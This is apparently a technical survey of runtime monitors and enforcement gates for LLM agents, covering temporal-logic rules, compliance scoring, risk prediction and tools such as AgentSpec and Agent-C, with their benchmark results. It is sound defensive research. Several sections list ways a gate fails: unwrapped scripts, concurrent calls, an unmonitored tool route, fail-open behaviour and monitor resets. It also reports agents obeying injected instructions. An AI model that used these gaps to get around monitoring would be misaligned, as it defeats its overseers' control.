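□ and ◇ are also commonly written G and F. Suppose the agent has searched five times and cited nothing. The monitor can't report a violation, because a single citation could still satisfy the rule. If the agent then cites something, the monitor can't report success either, because the agent might search again and stop without citing anything. The verdict therefore stays inconclusive until the run ends.

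"Inconclusive" here could mean either that the agent still has to provide a citation or that it doesn't. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) separates these cases by using four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, currently satisfied and currently violated. "Currently" means that the verdict would hold if the run ended at that point.

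| Event | State of the monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| search | Citation owed | Currently violated |
| cite | Nothing owed | Currently satisfied |
| search | Citation owed | Currently violated |
| End of run | Citation owed | Violated |

Their software translates each rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state at each event. This rule needs only the two states in the table, however long the run is. When the run ends, the current verdict becomes final. So if the harness stops an agent at its step limit just after a search, the run counts as a violation, even though the agent might have cited the source in its next call. A researcher who doesn't separate these runs from the ones the agent ended itself may mistake the effect of a short step limit for bad behaviour.

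Xiao and colleagues also divide each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, a rule about refunds might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and require the agent to stay within the authorised limit. If the service fails permanently, the rule no longer applies and the monitor doesn't report a violation by the agent. In an experiment, this can keep researchers from mistaking a faulty stub for an agent that breaks the rule.

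Some monitors offer fewer than four verdicts. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares a four-verdict framework with MonPoly on 18 traces of simulated medical evacuation missions. For the temporal rules, the framework's monitor and MonPoly fired at the same six of 32 time points. But MonPoly has only two verdicts, and it reported a definite violation in one case where the framework's overall verdict was more tentative. Two research groups could therefore count different numbers of violations even if their monitors agreed on every event.

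### What AgentLTL's rules check

AgentLTL has operators for the future but none for the past. It can still express the deletion rule in principle, using "weak until", written W:

∀*f*. (¬delete(*f*) W approve(*f*)).

In words, the agent doesn't delete a file until someone approves the deletion, and it never deletes the file if no one does. If approvals and deletions are always separate events, this is equivalent to the formula with ◆.

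The difficulty comes from AgentLTL's basic predicates. The paper's appendix defines Called(search) as true if the agent searched anywhere in the trace, whichever point the formula refers to. If a researcher writes the citation rule with Called, a run that cites first and searches afterwards will satisfy it. AgentLTL has a separate predicate for order, Before(approve, delete), but it compares only the first approval with the first deletion. It is true for the four-event run above, where the first approval comes before the first deletion but is for a different file. It is false if the agent never deletes anything, so a harmless run would fail. A researcher who notices these problems can avoid both by writing a custom predicate, which AgentLTL allows.

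### The compliance score

The monitors above return a verdict on one rule. To summarise a run under many rules, Elkoussy and Perez give each constraint *i* a weight *wᵢ* and calculate

*C* = 1 − (sum of *wᵢ* over the violated constraints) / (sum of *wᵢ* over all constraints).

The score is 1 if the agent satisfies every constraint and 0 if it violates all of them. Suppose there are three constraints: the agent deletes only approved files (weight 3), cites something after every search (weight 2) and makes at most 20 tool calls (weight 1). If it violates only the citation constraint, its score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.

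The formula doesn't determine the weights, and different weights can reverse a comparison between two agents. This can happen when agent A deletes an unapproved file but satisfies the other two constraints, while agent B deletes only approved files but omits a citation and makes too many calls.

| Weights for approval, citation and call limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
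| 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The agents behaved the same way in all three rows. A can be better than B, worse than B or equally good, depending on how bad the researcher considers an unapproved deletion.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, using simple arithmetic tools. The prompt described the procedure, and a program ran it correctly to produce a reference trace. Their software generated six groups of constraints from that trace. The overall order of calls has weight 4, the order of particular pairs of calls and the number of calls each have weight 3, and exact arguments have weight 1. They gave exact arguments a low weight because one early arithmetic mistake makes every later argument wrong, which would otherwise bring the score close to zero.

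The same kind of double counting remains in the constraints on order. When an agent gets the overall order wrong, it usually gets several pairs wrong too, and each pair has its own constraint. The pair constraints accounted for 55% to 77% of the weight the models lost. A mistake's effect on the score therefore depends on both the number and the weights of the constraints it breaks.

The score also measures compliance separately from success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs, but its average compliance was only 0.735 and it passed just 15.3% of the checks on overall order. Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance of 0.874 but was right only 43.3% of the time. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models take shortcuts when following the procedure becomes laborious, for instance by making calls in parallel that should be sequential. This may be harmless with arithmetic tools, but if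 an agent requests approval to delete a file and deletes it in parallel, the file could be gone before anyone replies.

A score of 0.9 from a long list of constraints could come from a missing citation or from an irreversible deletion. AgentLTL also outputs the result for each constraint, which readers need to tell the two apart. Elkoussy and Perez use the same constraints to block calls during a run and the same score as a reward in training, so a poor choice of weights can also affect what a model learns.

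### Estimating the chance of a future violation

The monitors described so far fire only when the agent has made, or is about to make, a forbidden call. Some researchers instead estimate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state later in the run, using a learned model of how it moves between states, like the one in AgentGuard.

Suppose a file-handling agent is either working, finished, or in the unsafe state of having deleted an unapproved file. At each step, a working agent has a 90% chance of continuing to work, an 8% chance of finishing and a 2% chance of making an unapproved deletion. Let *x* be the probability that a working agent ever makes one. It either does so at the next step or continues working and faces the same risk again, so

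*x* = 0.02 + 0.90*x*,

which gives *x* = 0.2. A risk of 2% per step has become a risk of 20% for the run. With more states there is one such equation for each, and a program called a probabilistic model checker solves them together.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, apply this method to household agents and simulated cars. One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

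1. An expert chooses yes-or-no predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each situation becomes a list of their values, so *n* predicates give at most 2ⁿ states.
2. The software counts the moves between states in recorded runs. In the example, 31 of the 184 recorded moves from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 16.85%.
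3. It adds one to the count of every move that is physically possible, including those that never occurred. If five moves were possible, the 31 out of 184 would become 32 out of 189, and a possible move that no one had observed would get a probability of 1/189, or about 0.5%, instead of zero.
4. During a new run, the software finds the agent's current state and calculates the probability that the run will stay safe. It raises an alert if this falls below a threshold, for example if the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9.

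An alert is a prediction, so a researcher can't count it as a violation. The agent might have returned to the kitchen in time.

The estimate also depends on how many runs the software has learned from. ProbGuard gives a condition under which, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the estimated chance of staying safe is within *ε* of the true one. Meeting that condition can take an enormous amount of data because small errors add up over many steps. Suppose that in the file-handling example the true risk per step were 1% instead of 2%, and the chance of finishing were 9%. The risk for the whole run would then be 10% instead of 20%, so an error of one percentage point per step becomes an error of ten over the run. The number of observations needed grows with the square of a factor that describes this amplification, and in the driving simulations that factor was between 10 million and 100 million.

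The researchers learned each driving model from only 30 traces, which they state is well below what the guarantee requires. They tested whether the warnings were useful anyway. At a threshold that raised no false alarms, the software warned of all seven violations, between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds in advance. The shortest warning would be useless to a driver. The driving software also contained no language model, so this test supports the method in general more than its use on agents.

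### When the agent or the task changes

ProbGuard learns its model before the monitored runs and doesn't update it during them. Its probabilities therefore describe the agent and tasks in the recorded traces. If the researcher switches to a new language model, rewrites the system prompt or adds harder tasks, the old probabilities may no longer apply, and the sampling guarantee doesn't cover the change. Even an alert can alter the agent's behaviour, because ProbGuard adds the warning to the agent's prompt.

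Koohestani's AgentGuard updates its model as new events arrive, but an estimate based on all past frequencies changes slowly. Suppose an agent made an unapproved deletion on 10 of 1,000 visits to some state, and its replacement does so on 20 of its first 100. The combined estimate is 30 out of 1,100, or 2.7%, even though the new agent's rate is 20%. Koohestani suggests combining the method with learning algorithms designed for changing environments.

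Both systems also assume that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This fails when relevant history is missing from the state. An agent that left the kitchen nine minutes ago is closer to breaking the stove rule than one that left ten seconds ago, but a model that records only "stove on, agent outside" will give both the same risk. ProbGuard can handle some deadlines by adding a countdown to the state, but it then has many more states to learn about.

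AgentGuard models the agent as a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their uncertain results. In the bug-repair example, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and searches for similar function calls 25% of the time. AgentGuard then uses a model checker to calculate the maximum probability of a successful fix, which assumes the most favourable choice at every step, however rarely the agent makes it. The result is an upper limit on the agent's chance of success in the learned model rather than a forecast. For an unsafe state, the maximum would be a worst case. Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and reports no measurements of how well it predicts failures.

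### From written policy to formal rule

Organisations write their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formulas. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for policies from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. One policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. Written as a formula, the rule for viewing an order requires that the agent has already looked up the customer by email, that the lookup succeeded, and that the order exists and belongs to that customer.

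The formal rule is clearer than the policy, which doesn't mention who owns the order, but it is narrower. It accepts only the email lookup, so on its own it would flag an agent that correctly identified the customer by name and postcode. It also covers only one tool, while the policy covers every task.

Another policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The condition Kamath and colleagues wrote for it accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", although they describe it as a faithful translation. A refund to someone else's gift card would therefore pass unless another check blocked it.

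These translations were at least close. They also report that frontier models can translate policies into their language, which would save a lot of work. Other measurements of machine translation are less encouraging:

- *LTLGuard* (2026) evaluates small language models that write formulas with "always" and "eventually", assisted by software that checks grammar and supplies examples. Mistral-Nemo-12B wrote 92.8% of formulas in valid notation, but only 67.1% had the right meaning. For the smaller Mistral-7B, the figures were 92.8% and 38.5%. The best result for Qwen2.5-14B was 78.6% with the right meaning.
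- *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) covers TLA+, a language for describing whole systems. At most 26.6% of attempts were valid, and 8.6% passed a check of their meaning with one of the prompting strategies.
- Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which between 24.8% and 34.2% of translations into a planning language were correct.

These rates aren't directly comparable, since a description of a whole system is much harder to write than one rule about deletions. Some of the models are also small or old. Across these results, though, valid notation is consistently a poor sign of correct meaning. A program can detect invalid notation immediately, but a valid formula with the wrong meaning produces a monitor that runs normally and gives wrong verdicts.

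The typical mistakes are easy to reproduce with the deletion rule. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that several models wrote an if-then condition in the wrong direction. Applied here, the rule might become

□ ∀*f*. (approve(*f*) → ◇delete(*f*)),

which requires the agent to delete every file that someone has approved. The four-event run satisfies this formula, because the agent does eventually delete f1, and the unapproved deletion of f2 goes unnoticed.

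*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a different mistake, found in an experiment with 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple negation when it meant "until a condition occurs". If a model did this with "Do not delete a file unless someone approves it", it might write

□ ∀*f*. (¬approve(*f*) → ¬delete(*f*)).

This formula checks only the current event. An approval and a deletion are separate events, so the monitor would flag both deletions, including the approved one. GPT-4o also missed delays implied in the requirements, and wrote that a result must follow immediately even though the system was allowed some time.

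A researcher can catch both mistakes by running the new monitor on a few short traces with known verdicts, such as the four-event run. This works less well for ambiguous policies, because the person choosing the verdicts may not notice that the policy has a second reading. *LTLGuard* lists several ambiguous requirements for which the model's formula differed from the expected one, and in such cases it isn't obvious that the model was wrong.

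*Automatic Translation* reports more encouraging results for requirements with a clear trigger, response and time span. Modern models often translated these correctly within a few attempts, but if only one of five attempts is correct, someone still has to identify it.

### Rules generated for AgentSpec

A formula's meaning matters because it determines the verdicts, so researchers can also judge generated rules by what they catch. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) did this with rules written by OpenAI's o1. An AgentSpec rule consists of a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. The researchers gave o1 a few example rules, a description of the agent and, for two of the three kinds of agent, a tenth of the dangerous cases as further examples. o1 then wrote the rules, including the code for the conditions, and the researchers tested them on the remaining cases.

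| Agent | Generated rules | Dangerous cases the rules caught |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 25 | 87.26% |
| Controls a household robot | 10 | 95.56% |
| Drives a simulated car | 6 | 5 of 8 scenarios |

Most of the failed rules were too narrow or too broad. A rule to protect configuration files recognised only the files named in the examples. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. o1 banned all pouring to prevent damage from spilled liquids, so the robot couldn't water a plant. In the driving scenarios, hand-written rules prevented all eight violations.

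The ban on pouring shows why the detection rate is not enough, since a rule that blocks everything catches every dangerous case. Wang and colleagues also tested the household robot on safe versions of the tasks, but their terms make the result hard to interpret. They use 95.56% both for the share of dangerous cases that the rules caught and for precision, which is normally the share of flagged cases that were dangerous. They also report a recall of 70.96%, which conflicts with the first use of 95.56% because recall is normally the share of dangerous cases caught. For the code agent, they don't report how often the generated rules fired on safe cases.

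### Rules about meaning

Some policies cannot be translated into monitors. A monitor can check whether an email contains a certain word, but not whether it is misleading or gives bad medical advice. Kekatos and colleagues call such rules content-semantic and estimate that about 29% of the STAC attacks fall into this group. For those attacks, their monitor could at best flag the act of sending the text.

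The boundary is less sharp than it seems, because even a rule about deletions depends on someone deciding which calls count as deletions. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names. One keyword for approvals, "ack" (short for "acknowledge"), also occurs in "Slack", so the software at first misclassified unrelated messaging tools as approvals. After correcting this, they compared the classification with hand-assigned labels for 54 tool names. About 90% of the classes the software assigned were correct, and it assigned 84% of the classes it should have. The logic applied to these classes is exact, but a misclassified tool can still lead to a wrong verdict.

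Researchers can sometimes approximate a question about meaning with a structural one. AgentSpec's hand-written rule against spills lists things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything else. Elkoussy and Perez wanted to know whether an agent's answers about a program's code were based on files it had read. Their rule requires every file name, identifier and number in an answer to appear in some tool result.

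This substitute accepts too many answers. An answer can mention only names from the files and still make a false claim about them. An agent that refuses to answer mentions no names, so it satisfies the rule automatically. In 1,917 runs, the rule accepted 20.9% of answers as grounded in the files, while an LLM judge that read the whole trace accepted only 6.4%. The judge is imperfect too, but one would expect a rule that checks names and ignores claims to accept more answers.

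The researcher can also use the judge for just one part of a rule. In "the agent must not send a threatening email unless a supervisor has approved it", a language model could decide whether an email is threatening, while the monitor keeps track of approvals. The approval check is then exact and repeatable, but the overall verdict can change whenever the judge's answer does.

Elkoussy and Perez point out that their logic can't express hyperproperties, which are properties of several runs considered together. One example is the rule "The agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test." A monitor that reads one trace at a time can't check this rule, because each run might look acceptable by itself and only a comparison between runs could reveal the difference.

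## Blocking or changing actions during a run

Enforcement means checking a tool call before the harness runs it, and blocking or changing the call if the monitor flags it. This protects the environment but also alters the run, because the agent reads the refusal and takes it into account when choosing its next step.

### One tool call through the gate

Suppose an agent has approval to delete a.txt and asks to delete b.txt. In Ferrando's AgenticRV, the call goes through five steps:

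1. **Hold.** A wrapper around the delete tool receives the request before the tool runs. It keeps the call waiting and sends a description of it to the monitors.
2. **Check.** The deletion monitor finds no approval for b.txt and returns a violation. Another monitor, which protects system folders, has no objection.
3. **Decide.** The software translates both verdicts into common terms (permit, reject, inconclusive or error) and combines them. Under one of the available policies, a single rejection is enough to refuse the call.
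4. **Release or refuse.** The wrapper doesn't run the tool, and the agent receives an error message where it expected a result.
5. **Record.** The log gets an entry for the refusal and its outcome.

A monitor can block an action only if the software holds the tool call until the monitor gives a verdict. Some software reports the call to the monitors but runs the tool without waiting, even when it sends the report first. A monitor connected this way can raise an alarm but can't prevent an action such as a deletion.

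Ferrando tested the gate on the incident-response agent described earlier, using a fixed script instead of a language model to choose the actions. The script made 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. The agent has two monitors, one for approvals and checkpoints and one for reports. Each monitor alone let two unsafe calls through, but together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe ones. A guarded call took about 0.3 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.2 milliseconds with eight, but the monitors in this timing test returned an answer immediately, so the figures exclude the time needed to evaluate a real rule.

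### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando also proves when such a gate prevents every violation. Let *u* be the sequence of effects completed so far, *x* the effect that the agent now proposes, and *L* the set of acceptable sequences. *L* must be a safety property in the sense defined in the first section, and the empty sequence must belong to it. The gate has to determine whether *ux*, the old sequence with the new effect added, belongs to *L*. Every completed sequence stays in *L* if four conditions hold:

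1. Every effect passes through a gate.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so *u* is what the agent has really completed at the moment of the check.
3. The gate rejects every *x* for which *ux* is outside *L*, and no call can proceed without its verdict.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, actually stops the call.

The proof is by induction. The sequence starts empty, and the empty sequence is in *L*. Now suppose *u* is in *L* and the agent proposes *x*. If the gate blocks *x*, the sequence is still *u*, which is in *L*. If the gate releases *x*, the sequence becomes *ux*, which must be in *L* because the gate would otherwise have stopped *x* under conditions 3 and 4. The sequence therefore remains in *L* after every proposal.

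Breaking any one of the conditions is enough to let a violation through:

- **An unwrapped call.** The agent runs cleanup.py, which deletes b.txt. The gate checks the command that starts the script, but the deletion itself never passes through the gate.
- **Two concurrent actions.** The agent must keep at least one of two backups, and it asks to delete both at once. The gate checks each request while both backups still exist, and releases both.
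- **A missed check.** The monitor receives only calls to a tool named delete_file. The agent uses move_file to put an empty file in b.txt's place. This call passes through the wrapper, but the monitor never evaluates it.
- **A failed block.** The monitor rejects the deletion, but someone has configured the wrapper only to observe. The log contains a rejection, and the file is gone anyway.

The proof also applies only to allowing and blocking calls. If the gate replaces a call with a different one, someone has to check the effect of the replacement too.

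Refusing calls can't enforce a rule that requires an action, such as a citation after every search, because the violation becomes final only when the run ends, and by then there is no call left to refuse. Xiao and colleagues therefore built a gate that blocks a call only when the violation is permanent and lets the agent continue while a citation is still missing. For safety properties, they prove that the gate agrees with a later check of the complete trace, provided the rule's assumptions about the environment held.

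### Attempts and effects

After a monitor refuses an action, the rest of the run depends on whether the monitor's rule covers attempts or completed effects. If an agent has approval to delete only f1, one monitor might apply the rule "the agent never requests an unapproved deletion" to the whole history of attempts, while another checks only whether the current deletion is approved.

| Event | Monitor of all attempts | Monitor of the current call |
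|---|---|---|
| approve(f1) | No violation | No violation |
| Agent requests delete(f2) | Violated; the gate refuses | Not approved; the gate refuses |
| Agent requests delete(f1) | Still violated; the gate refuses | Approved; the gate releases |

The first monitor is correct, because nothing the agent does later can undo the attempt. But if the gate blocks whenever this monitor reports a violation, it will refuse every later request, including harmless ones. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour. It may be appropriate if the first violation is supposed to end the task. Otherwise, it can ruin a measurement of how much the guard interferes with useful work. An agent that makes one bad request in its second step will fail the task, and the rule will appear incompatible with useful work.

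Resetting the monitor after each refusal is a flawed fix because it erases history needed to apply the rule. In the example, a reset would erase the record that deleting f1 was approved, so the gate would refuse the deletion. A reset can also make the gate too lenient. Suppose an agent may not send email after reading a secret file. If it reads the file, tries to send an email and is refused, a reset erases the record of the reading, and the second email goes out. Ferrando's solution keeps the full history but checks only the current request against it, while a separate audit monitor records past violations. In the scripted test, this gate refused a report containing a secret and later released a harmless one.

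### Failing open and failing closed

A monitor can crash or time out while the gate is holding a call. If that happens, a gate that fails open releases the call without a verdict, while a gate that fails closed blocks it. Only a gate that fails closed can satisfy the fourth condition for prevention.

If the gate fails open, it will let some harmful actions through while the monitor is down, and the rule will appear weaker than it is. A gate that fails closed will block actions during the same outages, causing the agent to fail some tasks and making the rule appear more disruptive than it is. The researcher can correct for either error only if the log distinguishes decisions based on a rule from those caused by a timeout.

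The environment can also fail, for example when a service that a rule relies on stops working permanently. Xiao and colleagues' monitor doesn't attribute such a failure to the agent, but their online gate blocks calls after it happens. A count of blocked calls can therefore include some where the agent did nothing wrong.

Blocking an action can also cause harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a procedure halfway can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If an agent has withdrawn money from one account and the gate then blocks the deposit into another, the money is in neither. Interrupting a procedure does no damage in their own experiments, which use arithmetic tools.

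### AgentSpec's rules

In AgentSpec, whose machine-written rules appeared in the previous section, a rule for deletions could look like this:

```
rule @approve_deletion
trigger delete_file
check !is_approved
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The rule applies only if every condition after "check" is true. "!" means "not", and is_approved would be a Python function that receives the user's request and the run so far. The notation has no operator like "once in the past", so any logic that depends on earlier events has to go inside that function.

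AgentSpec offers four responses. "Stop" ends the run, "user_inspection" asks a person whether to proceed, and "invoke_action" carries out an action the researcher defined in advance, such as increasing a car's following distance. The fourth, "llm_self_examine", tells the agent's model that it has broken a rule and asks for a corrective action.

Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand from the risk descriptions in existing benchmarks and tested them on the same benchmarks. They gave 750 risky instructions in 25 categories to an agent that writes and runs Python code. The agent tried to run a program in response to 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs in the user's role and allowed 58 to run because they judged them harmless. The guard stopped the other 275.

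The paper reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions, but the rules flagged only 79% of the programs the agent tried to run. Much of the difference comes from two categories in which the rules flagged none of the agent's 58 programs. An inspection found that these programs didn't contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Excluding the two categories raises the share to 91%, which may be how the researchers arrived at their figure, but that share still counts flagged programs that they later judged harmless.

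The experiment with a simulated household robot is easier to interpret because it includes runs with and without the rules. The robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous instructions without the rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so the rules were not simply blocking everything. But a rule written from a benchmark's own list of hazards should do well on that benchmark. A single rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases, which suggests that many of the cases were similar.

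Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole run. The first figure doesn't include the time a person takes to inspect a call or a model takes to reconsider it.

### Agent-C

Agent-C intervenes earlier than AgentSpec, while the model is still generating the tool call. In one τ-bench task, a customer asks to return a camera and supplies an order number. The policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity first, but the model begins by writing a call to get_order_details. Agent-C adds this call to the trace and translates the trace and the specification into a logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, then checks whether any continuation of the run could satisfy the specification. None can, because the identity check had to come before this call. Agent-C discards the call,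 returns to the point where the model chose the tool's name, and has the model choose again.

Going back in this way requires the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. Commercial providers don't supply all of these, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole reply and queries the model again. If the model uses up its attempts without producing an acceptable call, it receives an error message. Agent-C releases a call only if the solver finds a satisfying continuation, so it blocks the call when the solver runs out of time.

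Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complies before Agent-C releases a call, it still complies afterward. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime, which is a version of the one-at-a-time condition above.

The Agent-C evaluation covered τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 adversarial tasks in each setting where the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy. It tested three sizes of Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% for every model in every setting. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks but carried out the harmful request in five of the 17 adversarial ones.

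The 100% means the runs complied with rules Kamath and colleagues had written in Agent-C's language. A gate that releases only compliant calls should score perfectly against its own rules, so the result mostly confirms that the software works as the proof predicts. It does not show that the rules express the policy correctly, and the refund rule is too permissive about gift cards.

The share of tasks the agent completed is more informative, because no theorem guarantees it. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the ordinary tasks, with two other guards for comparison. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against the written policy.

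| Guard | Retail: complied (%) | Retail: complied and completed (%) | Airline: complied (%) | Airline: complied and completed (%) | Average time per task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 | 333 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 | 494 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 | 409 |
| Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 | 480 |

DynaGuard doubled compliance on the retail tasks, but the agent completed far fewer of them. Agent-C did best on the retail tasks, but AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks. AgentSpec's results depend on rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote for it, and its developers might have written better ones.

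Kamath and colleagues conclude that Agent-C usually makes agents more useful, but they count a task as successful only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The unguarded agent complied in 37.7% of retail tasks, so it could not have scored higher than that, however many requests it fulfilled. Some of Agent-C's advantage therefore comes from preventing violations that would have disqualified a finished task. Separate completion rates would be needed to determine how much the guard helped or hindered agents in completing tasks.

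One comparison kept the rules the same and changed only how Agent-C recovers from a refusal. With Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C returned to the tool's name and 36.5% when it queried the model again from the beginning. Compliance was 100% in both cases. How a guard recovers from a refusal can therefore affect an agent's measured ability, even when the rules are the same.

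### AgentLTL's three settings

Elkoussy and Perez tested this effect more directly. They gave seven models the same procedures to follow under three settings, with 360 runs per model in each:

- With **no enforcement**, the agent ran to the end, and the software scored the trace afterwards.
- Under **block-and-warn**, the software refused any call that broke a constraint and sent the agent a warning. If the agent's next call was exactly the same, the software treated this as a deliberate override and let it through.
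- Under **soft-block**, the software also refused the call and sent an error message, but ended the run after three violations of the same constraint.

The table shows average compliance, using the weighted score from the previous section.

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
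| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but in their table it has the lowest compliance for only three (Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6). For the other four, compliance was higher with soft-block than with no enforcement, though sometimes only slightly. Some of the differences, such as 0.004 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are small enough to be due to chance.

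The choice of setting affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash most. It gained more than any other model under block-and-warn, but did worse under soft-block than with no guard. On two of the hardest kinds of procedure, its share of correct answers fell from about 37% to about 17% under soft-block and rose to about 40% under block-and-warn. Elkoussy and Perez explain that ending a run keeps the agent from recovering from a mistake. It also keeps the agent from making the remaining calls that the procedure requires, which lowers its score further. The settings also differ in the override, but agents rarely repeated a blocked call, so most of the gap probably comes from ending the runs.

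The software used the same constraints, taken from the correct trace for each task, to block calls and to score the run, so a warning could help the agent find the expected order. The gains under block-and-warn therefore don't show that the models got better at following procedures. Average compliance rose by 0.09, but the share of correct answers rose by only about 0.02. Block-and-warn also made runs longer, while soft-block made them shorter, so the traces differ in more than the blocked calls.

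### Separating the agent from the guard

A run with enforcement measures the agent and the guard together. Suppose an agent deletes an unapproved file in 20 of 100 runs without a guard, and in none of 100 runs with one. The zero doesn't mean that the agent has become more careful. It may have tried just as often, or more often because each refusal prompted it to look for another route. To separate the two contributions, a researcher needs three arms:

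| Arm | What chooses the actions | What the guard does | What the arm measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | The agent | Records verdicts but releases every call | How the agent behaves without intervention |
| Scripted | A fixed list of safe and unsafe calls | Blocks | Whether the guard stops the right calls |
| Enforced | The agent | Blocks | How the agent and guard behave together |

The agent arms should use the same tasks, harness and starting files, and should repeat each task because agents behave differently from run to run. The difference between the arms is then the guard's effect on this agent and these tasks. The log-only arm lets harmful calls through, so the sandbox must contain them.

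None of the experiments above has all three arms. Ferrando's main test is a scripted arm. Elkoussy and Perez compare enforced runs with unguarded ones, and so does the household robot experiment. The Python experiment with AgentSpec has no unguarded arm, so it can't show how many of the blocked programs would have done damage.

The enforced arm can also provide some information about the agent alone. Until the first refusal, a gate that holds and releases calls changes nothing the agent can observe except for a short delay. The share of runs with at least one forbidden attempt should therefore be about the same in the enforced and log-only arms. If it isn't, the researcher should look for another difference between the arms, such as a system prompt that mentions the guard. Attempts after the first refusal are partly a response to it, so the researcher should count them separately.

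Some guards don't keep refused attempts in the trace. Agent-C, for example, discards a forbidden call before it enters the trace, so a run in which the model tried ten times to skip an identity check may look the same as one in which it never tried. Researchers who want to know how the model is inclined to behave need to log the discarded calls as well.

To study how a refusal affects the agent, a researcher could save the sandbox and the conversation at the first forbidden call, then run several continuations from that point, allowing the call in some and refusing it in others. All the continuations would share the same history, so a consistent difference in what the agent did next would come from the refusal. The researcher could also vary only the wording of the error message to find out whether an explanation leads the agent back to the permitted procedure or towards a way around the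 gate.

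## How the approaches compare on the same runs

Once a guard blocks a call, the agent's later actions are partly a response to the block, so two guards tested on live runs are soon checking different behaviour. Kekatos and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying thousands of published runs.

### Five general rules

Their five rules have the same form as the approval rule for deletions. Each requires approval before a certain kind of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. A script sorted the recorded tool calls into these kinds by keywords in the tools' names, and a monitor checked the resulting events. On STAC, VeriMon, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 chains as MonPoly and DejaVu.

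| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o, no defence) | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | The collection has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

For AgentDojo, the harmful runs are those in which the agent followed the planted instruction, and the harmless runs contain no planted instruction.

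None of AgentDojo's runs contains an approval, so a list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same verdicts as the monitor there. On STAC, the software recognised an approval in only six chains, including chain 395, which the monitor missed and a keyword list would have caught. These results therefore measure how well tool names predict harm and provide almost no evidence about temporal logic.

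Tool names predict harm poorly when an agent's ordinary work is risky. In AgentDojo's bank, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because users also ask the agent to move money. In the travel agency, the rules flagged only 16.5% of attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. On STAC, most of the chains the rules missed end in an action outside the five kinds, such as changing a calendar entry or a spam filter.

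The low detection rate on R-Judge has a different cause. Much of the harm in its records is in the text, such as bad advice or a leaked secret, and no rule about kinds of action can find it. A more specific rule can sometimes help. In one record, the agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the five rules covers granting access, but MonPoly flagged the record when given a rule requiring consent before permanent access.

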